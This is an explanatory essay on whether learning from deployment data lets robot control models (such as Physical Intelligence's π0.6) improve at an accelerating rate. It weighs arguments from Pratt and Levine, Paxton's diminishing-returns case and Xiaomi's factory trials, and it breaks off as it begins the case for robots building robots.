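# Do data feedback loops between AI systems and the robots they control lead to runaway capability growth?

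## How robots' data returns to the model that controls them

Robots in some warehouses, factories and laundromats now run on learned models instead of hand-written motion programs. These robots record what their cameras see, how their joints move and which attempts fail. Engineers can train the next version of the model on these records and send it back to the robots. This cycle is the deployment data loop, which people in robotics often call a data flywheel. A better model makes robots useful in more places, where they produce more data, so the loop might in principle reinforce itself. People disagree about whether capability growth would then accelerate until something outside the loop stops it, continue at a steady pace, or level off.

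The company Ultra runs such a loop with robot arms that pack online orders in customers' warehouses across the United States. The arms use π0.6, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In an account published by Physical Intelligence (2026), Ultra describes a robot that packed for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. When the model fails, a person intervenes to make sure the order is packed correctly, and the intervention becomes training data for the next model.

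The model that controls such a robot is called a policy, and it turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. A launch notice on the site of the startup investor Y Combinator describes an early Ultra policy that was trained on about two hours of examples. The policy took in two camera feeds and put out joint and gripper positions ten times a second. π0.6 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA begins as a model pretrained on images and text, so it can already recognize things like mugs and address labels to some extent, and further training teaches it to output robot actions. *RT-2* (2023) set out this method. According to Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on the field, RT-2's training mixed web material with robot recordings in which strings of whole numbers stood for the movements. The resulting policy could pick out an object "that could be used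 as a hammer", which it could not have learned from robot recordings alone.

### One missed grasp, from log to release

Suppose a packing arm closes its gripper on a padded envelope and lifts nothing. The arm may try again at once and succeed, but its model has learned nothing. New observations can change a robot's next action while the model's parameters stay the same, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) explain in a survey also titled *Physical AI*. Only training changes the parameters, and the record of the failure has to go through several steps before training can start.

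The robot's data is first recorded in a log, which should include what the policy received, what it commanded, what the safety software let through and what the arm then did. Shanghai AI Laboratory proposes also recording the policy's version and why the attempt ended, because the policy abandoning the attempt, a person pressing the emergency stop and an equipment failure have quite different implications for training.

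The data then needs a label that records the outcome. A robot can often detect whether it is holding something, but whether an order is well packed is harder to judge, so people or a second model have to decide. The label doesn't identify what caused the outcome. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that fails to secure a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the motion may have come too late. If an operator stepped in, the log must also mark when they took over, or training will treat the operator's actions as the policy's.

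Engineers then select which data to use. The Shanghai monograph describes an imaginary fleet that opens drawers in office kitchens. The fleet uploads every operator takeover and every pull with unusual forces, but only a sample of the routine successes. At one site, the drawers keep stalling after a grasp that looks correct in the logs. Engineers have to return with a force-sensing gripper to discover that these drawers have a soft-close damper. More camera footage from the site would not have shown this as directly.

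Engineers add the selected recordings to the fleet's earlier data and retrain the policy. They then test the candidate against the current version on objects and sites that they kept out of training. If it does no better, they keep the current version, and the round has added data without improving the robots. After many rounds of choosing whichever policy scores best, the policies begin to fit the test, and engineers need a new one. A candidate that passes goes out to the fleet, usually in stages. Ambi Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, has said that it usually takes about a month between upgraded models. Data from a missed grasp may therefore take weeks to help any robot, which limits the speed of the feedback loop.

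### How training uses the recording

The oldest and simplest method is imitation learning, which trains the model to copy recorded actions. Usually a person supplies these by teleoperation, or controlling the robot remotely. The model predicts each action from the camera images and joint positions recorded just before it, and training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what the person did. Every hour of examples takes an hour of a skilled person's time, and the model can hardly become better than the person it copies.

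A robot trained to imitate a teacher may make many more mistakes than its error rate on the teacher's examples suggests. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered a policy that errs with probability ε at each step in situations the teacher met. Over a task of T steps, it makes about T²ε mistakes in the worst case, rather than Tε, because one mistake puts the policy in a situation the teacher never showed it, where further mistakes are more likely. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes rather than 0.1.

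Their remedy, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), lets the partly trained policy act, then asks the expert for the right action in each situation the policy reached. It adds these answers to the earlier data and retrains the policy on all of it. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a wrong step with few further mistakes.

People find it awkward to name the right action without having full control, and on a real machine this can be dangerous. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) therefore had the expert take over. Their policy steered a car between stationary vehicles. When it headed for trouble, the expert took the wheel, brought the car back to safety and returned control, and only the recovery entered the training data. Human correction in robotics usually works this way today. The policy started from 10,000 labelled moments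 of expert driving, and each later round added 2,000 more, except the last, when the policy drove too well for the expert to provide that many corrections. This is a problem for the feedback loop because a policy that learns only from corrections receives fewer of them as it improves, unless somebody gives it harder tasks.

Correcting a robot also requires someone to watch it. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) criticizes HG-DAgger for needing one expert per robot. It proposes calling a person only when the measured contact forces differ from the predicted ones, so that one expert can supervise several robots. Corrections also can't teach everything, since an operator can rescue a dropped box but will rarely show the robot how to work a little faster.

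Reinforcement learning trains a policy from the outcomes of its own attempts, but it is hard to work out which action caused a success or failure. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a company post, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the filter handle into an espresso machine because, much earlier, it picked the handle up at the wrong angle. The company's method, Recap, uses a second model to predict, at any point in an attempt, how many steps remain until success. An action's "advantage" is positive if it brings success nearer than predicted and negative if it pushes success further away. The company trains the policy on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and instructs it to produce good ones when the robot is working.

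In the technical paper of the same name, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) applied Recap to assembling cardboard boxes. Each of two rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and another 360 with operator interventions. The number of boxes finished per hour fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second. For T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and the second mainly increased speed. People still gave the demonstrations that got the policy started, judged whether attempts had succeeded and reset the scene between them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that needs no further demonstrations or corrections once a starting policy exists, though it also depends on a judgment of each attempt.

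### Why a robot example costs more than a web page

A web page can be used as training data with almost no changes. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that a language model can be given a passage with the end hidden and made to predict what comes next, with the hidden text serving as the correct answer. A single page provides many such exercises, and its author wrote it for other reasons, at no cost to the AI company.

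A training example for a robot has to pair what the robot sensed with the action that followed. Video of a person folding a shirt lacks half of this pair because it records neither motor commands nor forces. Complete pairs normally have to come from a real or simulated robot. Teleoperation requires a robot and an operator for every hour of recording, and Potter understands that only a fraction of the resulting data is useful for training. Shanghai AI Laboratory cites one academic collection that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to produce 76,000 recordings. Attempts on real robots also wear out equipment and use energy, and a failed attempt may break something.

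Simulation is far cheaper. A project described in the same monograph generated 780,000 simulated recordings in 11 hours. But in simulation a program computes what happens when the gripper meets the object, and engineers must check its results against real hardware before they can rely on them. Deployment also lowers the cost of data, because the customer pays for the robot's time and the recordings are a by-product. Labels, takeovers and tests still cost money.

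### Feedback that grows and feedback that fades

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes the last step of the loop as sending the improved policy back out "to collect broader and more informative experience". The hope of acceleration depends on that step, and it has a modest version and an ambitious one.

A loop is self-sustaining if each round yields the useful data and added deployment that the next round needs, without new human teaching or outside data. Ultra's loop, as the company describes it, is not self-sustaining, because people still supply corrections. Runaway growth also requires the loop to keep raising the percentage rate of growth until some outside limit stops it. Saturation is the stage at which more data of the same kind barely improves performance.

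An example with invented numbers shows how much these differ. Suppose a fleet can do 1,000 kinds of job and the first round of retraining adds 100. Growth after that depends on how many more kinds of job the data from those 100 make possible.

| What later rounds add | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many jobs as the round before | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,150 | 1,175 | 1,188 | 1,194 |
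| The same number as the round before | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| 10% more than the round before | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,210 | 1,331 | 1,464 | 1,611 |
| Enough to raise growth by two percentage points a round | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,232 | 1,404 | 1,629 | 1,922 |

In the top row, the fleet improves in every round and each improvement contributes to the next, but the total levels off below 1,200. Adding 10% each round gives exponential growth, which would be remarkable in an industry, but it isn't runaway growth because the rate stays at 10%. Only the bottom row shows runaway growth. Evidence that robots get better by learning from their own work is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

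The gains from a robot's data can saturate quickly. In *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025) sent a robot along the shelves of an East Asian library to photograph books, used the library's catalogue to filter out wrong labels, and retrained the model that read the titles. The model's accuracy rose from 32% to 72%, but most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data, and later hours added little. The robot scanned the shelves by a preset routine, so the result doesn't cover policies that control movement. It also covers only one task, and the loop could still grow if a better model made other tasks possible. A plateau may just as easily come from a missing sensor or an inadequate model as from exhausted data.

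### Three loops that arguments run together

The deployment data loop improves the policy. Robots might also help build more and better robots, and this production loop could multiply their number even if the policy did not improve. Separately, AI systems might speed up AI research, which could produce training methods that let models learn more from the same recordings.

The Shanghai monograph contains an early hint of that research loop. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used video of a robot's workspace to build a simulation of the scene, then developed a control program by testing it in the simulation. Of 18 tasks, 10 succeeded in simulation, and 8 of those also succeeded on real robot arms. This kind of work can improve robots without a deployed fleet.

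The loops can strengthen one another, since more robots gather more data and better methods let a model learn more from the same data. A year of fast progress in robotics is therefore weak evidence for any one loop. Attributing the progress to the deployment data loop would require evidence that it came from data the robots recorded while working.

People disagree about which of these loops matters and how strongly it compounds. Some expect wide deployment to start an accelerating loop, in which better policies lead to more work for robots and the data from that work improves the policies further. Others expect each new batch of deployment data to improve the policies less than the last, so that robots keep getting better but ever more slowly. Still others think the most important loop is robots building robots, because the number of robots can compound even after their data has stopped adding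 much.

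## The case that deployment starts an accelerating loop

The argument that shared experience could make robots improve very fast is older than the models that now control them. Gill Pratt oversaw the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a robot contest run by a US military research agency. As the contest ended, Pratt (2015) suggested in *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* that two new technologies could combine in a "virtuous cycle of explosive growth": cloud robotics, in which robots use a network to share what each of them learns, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on millions of examples and would let the robots generalize from that shared experience. The title refers to the rapid diversification of animal life about half a billion years ago, perhaps because some animals had evolved vision. Deep learning had recently improved machine vision too.

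Pratt, in a passage quoted on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, estimated that people communicate at about 10 bits per second and robots at over a billion, roughly 100 million times faster. A person takes decades to learn enough to add to common knowledge, while a new robot can start with what earlier robots learned and contribute almost at once. LA TechWatch quotes James Kuffner, who coined the term "cloud robotics" in 2010, as saying that 100 robots can gather as much data in 100 hours as one robot can in 10,000.

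Pooling therefore brings data sooner, but it doesn't make an hour of data more useful. If 100 robots do the same job, they may mostly record the same events. Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Kling's blog, is how a robot would know what hadn't worked unless a person told it.

Pratt discussed an objection from computer chess, citing the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Chess programs beat the best human players, yet none can play even tic-tac-toe. Robots might likewise get better at well-defined jobs while most of the world's problems stay out of reach. Pratt replied that programmers build the rules of chess into a chess program, whereas deep learning assumes little about its subject. It had already worked for speech and vision, and had improved faster than experts expected. This shows that one learning method can serve many tasks, but not that a robot's experience of one task helps it with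 another, which the loop also requires. The blog Afflictor, which reprinted part of the essay, reports that Pratt expected the field to speed up once researchers solved the "generalizable knowledge representation problem", which is roughly how to store what a robot has learned in a form that applies to new situations.

Pratt gave no date, and Hsu's *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means* quotes him as writing that "the timing of tipping points is hard to predict". In April 2026 Pratt, who now runs the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), told IEEE Spectrum that the moment for humanoid robots had come. But TRI's summary of the interview, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, lists reasoning, limited data and hype cycles as remaining obstacles.

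### Getting the loop started

Sergey Levine worked on pooled experience at Google. Google Research's *How Robots Can Acquire New Skills from Their Shared Experience* gives the motive: a robot that learned only from its own experience could take far too long to become useful. Levine later co-founded Physical Intelligence, and in September 2025 he set out his expectations in Dwarkesh Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a podcast interview. Together, Pratt's and Levine's arguments come to something like this:

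1. Robots that run the same policy can share whatever any of them learns.
2. Once the policy is good enough for real work, customers put robots in more places.
3. Robots in more places meet more varied objects, jobs and mishaps, and record them.
4. Training on these recordings broadens the policy's skill, so customers find more uses for the robots and deploy them more widely still.

Whether growth then speeds up depends on how much each step adds to the next, and Levine offers no estimate of it.

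Levine prefers to forecast when the "flywheel" will start rather than when robots will be finished. To start it, a robot has to do something people actually want done, and do it well enough that they use it for real work. He hoped this was one or two years away and thought a single-digit number of years was very realistic. He pointed out that a robot with a narrower job can start work sooner. But it also gathers narrower data, so the easiest way to start the loop early may provide little data for further improvement.

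Levine takes the same approach to the quantity of data. Nobody knows how much a general-purpose robot needs, he said, so he finds it more useful to ask how much would get the loop going. Physical Intelligence's robot data was then between 10 and 100 times smaller than the datasets developers use to train models on images and text together. Patel asked why the company didn't simply hire 100 times as many operators. Levine answered that more of the same data could take a robot from 10 tasks to 100, but customers also need robots to be reliable, quick and sensible in rare situations. His team was still working out which data would produce those qualities. A working fleet would supply some of it without anyone planning the collection, because the robots would encounter rare situations while working for customers.

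### Help from people, and mistakes that do little harm

Levine expects robots to start out working alongside people, who have good reason to help them succeed. At first, people help by taking control of the robot. While developing π0.5, an earlier model than the one Ultra uses, the company found that once a policy was good enough, it could also learn from speech. Someone could tell the robot to pick up the cup, then put it in the sink, and these instructions improved the model. Levine expects later models to learn from watching people and from ordinary remarks between colleagues.

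This part of his case comes closest to an argument for acceleration. Teleoperation needs equipment and a skilled operator, while almost anyone can tell a robot where to put a cup. If each better model can learn from a cheaper and more plentiful kind of teaching, each improvement will cost less than the last. Levine makes a similar point about learning from trial and error, which takes far too long for a model starting from scratch and goes much faster for one with a good foundation. But the easiest lessons may come first, and a robot that already clears the table on request may need a more expert teacher for whatever it still gets wrong.

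Patel raised the slow progress of self-driving cars, which Google began developing in 2009. Levine replied that machine perception had become far better since then, and that many household and workshop mistakes do little harm. A parent might let a child wash the dishes unsupervised, but would never let the child learn to drive that way. A robot that folds a shirt badly can fold it again, producing both a finished shirt and a record of the mistake and its correction. Levine accepts that some manipulation tasks are dangerous, and for those he relies on the common sense of models trained on text and images, which can guess what a "slippery floor" sign implies without learning from a fall.

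These advantages make it easier to begin. They also favour certain jobs, so a fleet of robots may learn to handle laundry faster than hot oil or frail patients.

### From making coffee to running the coffee shop

Levine expects the scope of robots' work to widen as it did for coding assistants. Early assistants completed a function that a programmer had begun, and by 2025 the best could write most of a routine change to a program. A robot might likewise begin by making coffee and end up running the whole coffee shop. When Patel pressed him for a date by which a robot could run a household as well as a human housekeeper, Levine gave a median estimate of five years, or around 2030. He said this would depend on some luck and on research that combines known ideas in the right way. He declined to estimate what share of all physical work robots would do by then.

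Patel doubted that a robot could move so easily from making coffee to running a coffee shop. Baristas also restock, move between the counter and the till, and fix the machine. If every such skill needs thousands of recorded examples, people will have to add the skills one at a time. A robot that only makes coffee will collect very little data on restocking, however many cups it makes.

Levine answered that a model trained on sufficiently varied behaviour begins to combine what it knows in new ways. A language model can write a recipe in the phonetic alphabet used in dictionaries, although it has almost certainly never seen such a recipe. His company's laundry robot once picked up two T-shirts by accident and, to the engineers' surprise, threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. When the engineers dropped other things on the table, the robot put those back too. It also stood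 a fallen shopping bag upright, though Levine supposed that the training data included someone picking up a bag. These are small recoveries within a familiar job, whereas running a shop would require the same ability across jobs that the robot has never done.

The loop also requires robots to become common, and Levine pointed to their falling prices. The research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000. He later bought arms for his university laboratory at $30,000 each, and by 2025 Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 per arm. Better policies can also lower the price, because a robot that uses visual feedback to correct small errors doesn't need the precise mechanics of a traditional factory arm. Better models can therefore widen deployment by making robots cheaper, as well as by letting them do more jobs, and more robots produce more data.

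Capability does not guarantee wide use, though. Patel noted that AI companies were then earning perhaps $20–30 billion a year from language models, while knowledge work was worth $30–40 trillion. By that measure, the models were doing about a thousandth of the work, even though they could hold a convincing conversation and write software. Levine attributed the gap to the models' limited scope, which he said was growing every year, and expected robots to follow the same pattern. If they do, going from a better policy to wider deployment could be the slow step in the loop.

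### The objection from language models

Language models are also the obvious test of the idea, because they went into wide use first. Patel objected that their deployment had produced no obvious loop of this kind, since neither Anthropic's Claude nor OpenAI's GPT was learning every job in the economy from its users.

Levine said that such a loop was very close to working and that he was certain many organizations were building one. He added that a version with people in it arguably already existed, since every company that deploys a language model studies how the model behaves and then changes that behaviour. The hard part is extracting a reliable signal from all that use about what the model should do differently, and training on it without making the model unstable.

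He saw no deep reason why robots should be different, only some practical advantages. Anyone can see that a T-shirt is badly folded, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. The robot can also try again on the spot, which a chatbot rarely can once the user has acted on its answer.

The reply makes it plausible that deployment can improve a model, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that improvement accelerates. When staff have to study the model's behaviour and decide what to change, progress depends partly on how many staff there are and how fast they work. Robots are also at a disadvantage in one respect, because software can reach millions of new users without anyone building a machine for each of them. If software deployment on that scale had not started an obvious loop by 2025, a much smaller fleet of robots could start one only if the visibility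 of their mistakes mattered a great deal.

### Continuous improvement, acceleration and runaway growth

Patel used the word "explosion" in the interview, while Levine spoke of a "self-sustaining and ever-growing data-collection recipe". Levine explained that by "self-sustaining" he meant that gathering the data should itself be useful work. He would like the robots to learn by reinforcement learning, which lets them act alone, but he also accepts a mixture of autonomous work and human help. The loop he describes could therefore pay for itself without being self-sustaining in the stricter sense of needing no human teaching. The stock of data could also keep growing while skill grows at a steady or falling rate. Levine forecasts continuous improvement and a large result by about 2030, but he does not say that the percentage rate of growth will rise.

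Pratt's language is stronger but less definite. He wrote that the two technologies "could" produce explosive growth, but the trends he built on in computing, storage and communications were exponential rather than runaway. By explosive growth he might have meant that kind of exponential growth or something faster. The Cambrian comparison is also mainly about variety, and many new kinds of robot could appear without each one learning faster than the last.

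Deepak Pathak of Skild, which is building software to control any kind of robot, told Fortune (2026) that the company that deploys first will win because its robots will generate the data that makes the system smarter. This is a claim about competition, and a company could keep such a lead even if the whole industry improved at a constant pace. Runaway growth would require more than any of the three has claimed. The gains from deployment would have to keep outpacing the rising difficulty of further improvement.

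### Paying work since the interview

By Levine's test, the loop had arguably started by February 2026. That month, Physical Intelligence reported that its models were packing orders for Ultra's customers and folding laundry for Weave Robotics, which had a robot working in a San Francisco laundromat. Weave found that a version of π0.6 pretrained with its data needed 50% fewer human interventions per load than a version pretrained without it, and had 42% fewer runs of repeated missed grasps. Ultra found that adding its data increased the number of items packed per hour.

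Ultra also saw marked progress from π0 through π0.5 to π0.6, "with no signs of slowing down". This is weaker evidence for the loop, since the models changed in other ways between generations. Weave's comparison isolates the effect of the data much better, but it covers one addition of data to one job. A test for acceleration would need several successive additions, and a check on whether the later ones also let the robots do new jobs. Weave must also fold twice as many loads to collect the same number of corrections, because each load now needs half as many interventions.

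In March 2026, Physical Intelligence gave its models memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes, and in April it released π0.7, for which it reports a "step-change in generalization". The robot housekeeper that Levine described to Patel would work for six months or a year from a single set of instructions.

Physical Intelligence has also used Pratt's metaphor, predicting a "Cambrian explosion of robotics applications". On October 13, 2026, it opened a trial service that lets other companies upload data, adapt its latest models and run them on their own robots. This could put the same family of models on robots in far more places than the company could reach alone. It will strengthen the deployment data loop only if data from those robots is used to train the shared model, and if data from one setting, such as a laundromat, helps robots in another, such as a warehouse.

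## The case that deployment data brings diminishing returns

A robot can do paid work all day and record almost nothing that would improve its model. The roboticist Chris Paxton (2026), in *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, argues that most deployments are like this. Paxton accepts that real-world data is scarce and that robotics companies need the revenue. But he thinks the data is worth much less than people in the field assume, because of what customers require:

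1. For most real jobs, a robot has to succeed in roughly 97 to 99.9% of attempts, or more.
2. The easiest way to get there is to constrain the job, so that the robot handles the same few objects in the same place.
3. A job this constrained teaches the robot little that helps with the next one.
4. As the policy improves, it fails less often, and informative failures become hard to find.

If this is right, a robotics company can do well without a working loop. Paxton's example is a robot from Sanctuary AI that inserts plugs. Before the robot starts work, engineers can cover nearly everything that might happen at such a station, so a small policy is enough and the robot doesn't need to learn on the job. Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* mentions a robot from the Chinese company AgiBot that worked on a tablet production line for 64 hours with a 99.99%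 success rate, but adds that the line was designed for the exercise.

The first step may be the weakest. Paxton gives no source for the range, and customers care about whether the job gets done rather than how well the policy performs unaided. Ultra's robot packed real orders with human help at 96.4% autonomy, slightly below the range. A customer who accepts such help can also accept a less constrained job, where more goes wrong and the robot has more to learn, although someone has to pay the helpers.

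### What a rare failure costs

When a robot's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, failures fall from one attempt in 100 to one in 1,000, so each failure takes ten times as many attempts to observe. One failure is seldom enough. Paxton points out that current methods often need a lot of data on a particular kind of problem before the policy can handle it. Suppose engineers want 50 examples of a fault that causes a tenth of all failures, and a robot makes one attempt a minute during an eight-hour shift.

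| Success rate | Attempts per failure | Attempts for 50 examples of the fault | Robot shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 5,000 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 50,000 | 104 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,042 |

A fleet of 100 robots would complete the 1,042 shifts in about ten and a half working days, so a company with many robots can still find rare faults. But if the fleet becomes ten times as reliable, it has to make ten times as many attempts each day to get the same number of failures to learn from.

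Counting only failed attempts misses some useful data. A robot that misses a grasp twice and then packs the order has recorded two mistakes, even though the order counts as a success. Successful attempts also differ in speed, and reinforcement learning can use that difference, as Physical Intelligence's Recap method did with laundry. The shortage of useful data is therefore worst for training that relies on human correction.

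### Xiaomi's four months

Paxton's example of slow progress is a humanoid robot that installs self-tapping nuts in a car factory owned by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. According to Clubic, the task is difficult because the nut's grooved surface makes the robot grip it slightly differently each time, and a magnet shifts the part during handling.

Xiaomi's own figures match Paxton's. In March 2026 the company announced a three-hour autonomous run in which the robot installed the nuts on both sides correctly 90.2% of the time, at the line's pace of 76 seconds a cycle (ChinaEVHome, *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot*, 2026). After four more months of work the rate was 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers (TechNode, *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory*, 2026).

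Three hours at this pace is about 142 cycles, which would give 14 failures to learn from at the March success rate but only three at the July rate. The improved robot would have to work for almost 15 hours to fail as many times as it would have in three hours in March. It is also still far from the standard that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, set that month. Zhang and Xing, in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories*, quote Lei as saying that a factory needs a 100% success rate across 10,000 tasks, and at 98% the robot would fail 200 of them.

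Whether four months is slow depends on how one measures progress. The success rate rose by less than eight percentage points, but the failure rate fell by four fifths, from 9.8% to 2%. If the company could repeat that reduction every four months, the robot's success rate would pass 99.9% after another eight months. Paxton's argument implies that it can't, because each reduction leaves fewer failures to work with. Two measurements are too few to show whether progress was already slowing, so the example shows that reliability takes time, but not that returns were diminishing.

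The measurements are also rough. Christa notes in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that Xiaomi did not report the number of cycles, what it counted as an error, or whether the rate included rework or human help. If the July test was as short as the one in March, one more failure would have lowered the success rate by 0.7 percentage points, most of the remaining gap to human workers.

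It is also unclear how much of the gain came from deployment data. Zhong (2026), in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*, credits both data from the production line and changes to the motion-control software. Xiaomi had also trained the robot in simulation before the factory trial, using thousands of virtual robots and hundreds of millions of random disturbances. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes the March trial as a supervised "internship". In November, ITHome's *小米机器人首次完成汽车工厂8小时产线级作业验证* (2026) reported the first eight-hour test on the line but gave no success rate.

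### How much of a recording is new

Paxton writes that Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence has made similar points about deployment. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* develops the underlying idea, which concerns novelty, from the history of language models. For several years, developers improved these models mostly by making them larger and adding more web pages. This worked because, once developers had removed duplicates, almost every page contained something new, even if it was only a new kind of typing error. The models therefore couldn't rely on memorizing. Vedder calls web crawling a "Novelty Pump" and says that robotics has no comparable source.

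Even the web contains a lot of repetition. Vedder cites one collection of pages that shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its size, when developers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and other useless text. The log of a robot that installs the same nut every 76 seconds would presumably shrink far more if filtered the same way. A bigger web crawl is usually more varied because millions of people write pages for different purposes, but a bigger log from one workstation mostly adds repetitions of the same task.

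Vedder also considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task until it is reliable, and would rather have robots practise in simulation. Part of the difficulty is therefore the human labour required.

### A count of possible scenes

Paxton uses a calculation to show how much there is to explore. Take a robot with two arms on a mobile base. Three numbers give the position and heading of the base, and one gives the height of the torso. Each hand needs six numbers for its position and orientation, and each gripper needs one for how far it is open. That makes 18. Every object in the scene adds another six, so a scene with N objects takes 18 + 6N numbers. If each number can have only ten values, the count of possible configurations is 10 to the power of 18 + 6N:

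| Objects | Numbers needed | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 48 | 10⁴⁸ |
| 10 | 78 | 10⁷⁸ |

Paxton compares the last figure to the number of atoms in the known universe and calls the first figure "manageable". But a billion robots, each trying one configuration per second, would need about 30 million years to get through even the first, so no fleet will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of these scenes.

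A model that generalizes doesn't need data from every possible arrangement of objects. If a mug moves two centimetres to the left, the right grasp moves with it, and a policy that has learned this relationship can handle positions that weren't in its training data. Many objects are also irrelevant to the job, and a robot that clears ten objects from a table can often deal with them one at a time. If each object has a million possible positions, the ten have 10⁶⁰ joint arrangements, but handling them separately leaves only 10⁷ positions in total. Paxton himself says that only limited regions of the space are useful.

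Recent results fit this. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, and it worked in surroundings absent from its training data. At ten moments per second, 100,000 hours contain 3.6 billion moments, or about one for every 280 trillion configurations in the one-object count. Almost everything the policy encounters is new in Paxton's sense, but much of it is similar enough to the training data for the policy to work.

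Objects do interact, though. When a jar is wedged behind another, or a bag catches on the edge of a box, the robot can't treat the two objects separately. The count also leaves out weight, friction and softness, and six numbers cannot describe the shape of a crumpled shirt. These objections don't undermine Paxton's more careful claim that, in a space this large, engineers can easily overlook a small region that turns out to matter. The recordings behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also came from people using handheld grippers rather than from robots at work, so the policy's breadth is not evidence that deployment supplies novel data.

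### Where new situations could come from

Paxton makes an exception for homes, which provide a steady supply of new situations. Weave Robotics and 1X, which makes humanoid robots for the home, can have a person take over remotely when a robot faces an unfamiliar task, but Paxton calls this an "excruciating, difficult way" to collect the right data. Driving is another exception, because that single task is valuable enough to justify almost endless data collection. Still, Paxton notes that Tesla's driving data alone did not produce a working robotaxi.

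Paxton counts Ultra's box packing among the tasks that companies can saturate with data, but Ultra would probably disagree. In its account for Physical Intelligence, Ultra describes a "long tail" of problems from differences in products, soft packaging, customers' procedures and the machines around the robot. Ultra has an interest in saying so, but a packing robot will have to handle new products whenever a shop changes its stock. Even among the jobs that robots already do, some are much more constrained than others.

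The best reply to Paxton is that engineers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. At a Siemens factory in Germany, a robot had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, fit it into the space left in a cardboard package and keep it low enough for the package to close. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how a team adapted Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to the job by repeatedly training and testing it, then recording extra examples of how to recover from the failures they saw. They collected 2,535 recordings in total, or about ten hours. That is very little data, but collecting it took several rounds of skilled work for a single task.

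Robots can also practise the difficult part of a job. GameStar's *Die KI braucht euch bald nicht mehr* describes ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia and two university partners in which coding agents run the training of real robot arms. After a robot installs a graphics card, it pulls the card out and returns it to the starting position, so nobody has to reset the scene. The researchers report a 99% success rate on demanding tasks. This kind of practice can produce hundreds of attempts at a step that goes wrong once a week in a warehouse. A reader of Paxton's essay suggested also training separate policies to seek out difficult situations for the main policy.

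In both cases, deployment would still be useful for finding out what to practise. Nomagic, which sells warehouse robots, argues that live operation in its own business reveals the problems that matter, which engineers can then fix with a few demonstrations, simulation or reinforcement learning. So one rare failure can be far more useful than one training example. But the practice takes robot time that no customer pays for, and it also takes staff unless it is automated. Paxton similarly advises companies without a varied enough environment to find an excellent operations team that can invent new tasks.

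Moving robots to harder jobs also produces new failures to learn from. Evan Beard, who runs a robot maker, argued in the newsletter Not Boring in January 2026 that progress will come from "climbing the gradient of variability", meaning that robots will take on work with a wider variety of tasks, settings and unusual events. Xiaomi has begun to do this. By July its robots were also sorting side panels for car consoles and folding parts bins, with a success rate of 90% on each. They failed at these jobs five times as often as at installing nuts, so they had much more to learn from the new work.

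However, 90% is roughly where the nut job started, and it is too low for most customers. If every new job needs months of work to become reliable, a company with a fixed number of engineers will add jobs at a constant pace at best. The pace can rise only if experience from earlier jobs makes later ones quicker to learn, which is called transfer.

Paxton expects scale to solve the problem of diminishing returns eventually, because there will be many more robots each year and their combined data could train general-purpose models even if each deployment adds little. This requires the robots to do interesting things and their owners to share the data. It also assumes that people or machines will build the growing number of robots.

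## The case that robots building robots matter more than data

If robots could do all the work of making robots, from mining ore to final assembly, their number could grow exponentially even if the policy that controls them never improved again. Unlike Pratt and Levine, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast that growth might be. They wrote their paper, *The Industrial Explosion*, at Forethought, a research organization, and call it a rough note. Data from working robots plays very little part in their argument.

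### Why factories would follow software

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before physical work. The thinking in AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work does, and it leaves documents and meeting notes that a model can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. An "intelligence explosion", a self-reinforcing rise in AI's cognitive abilities, would therefore come first.

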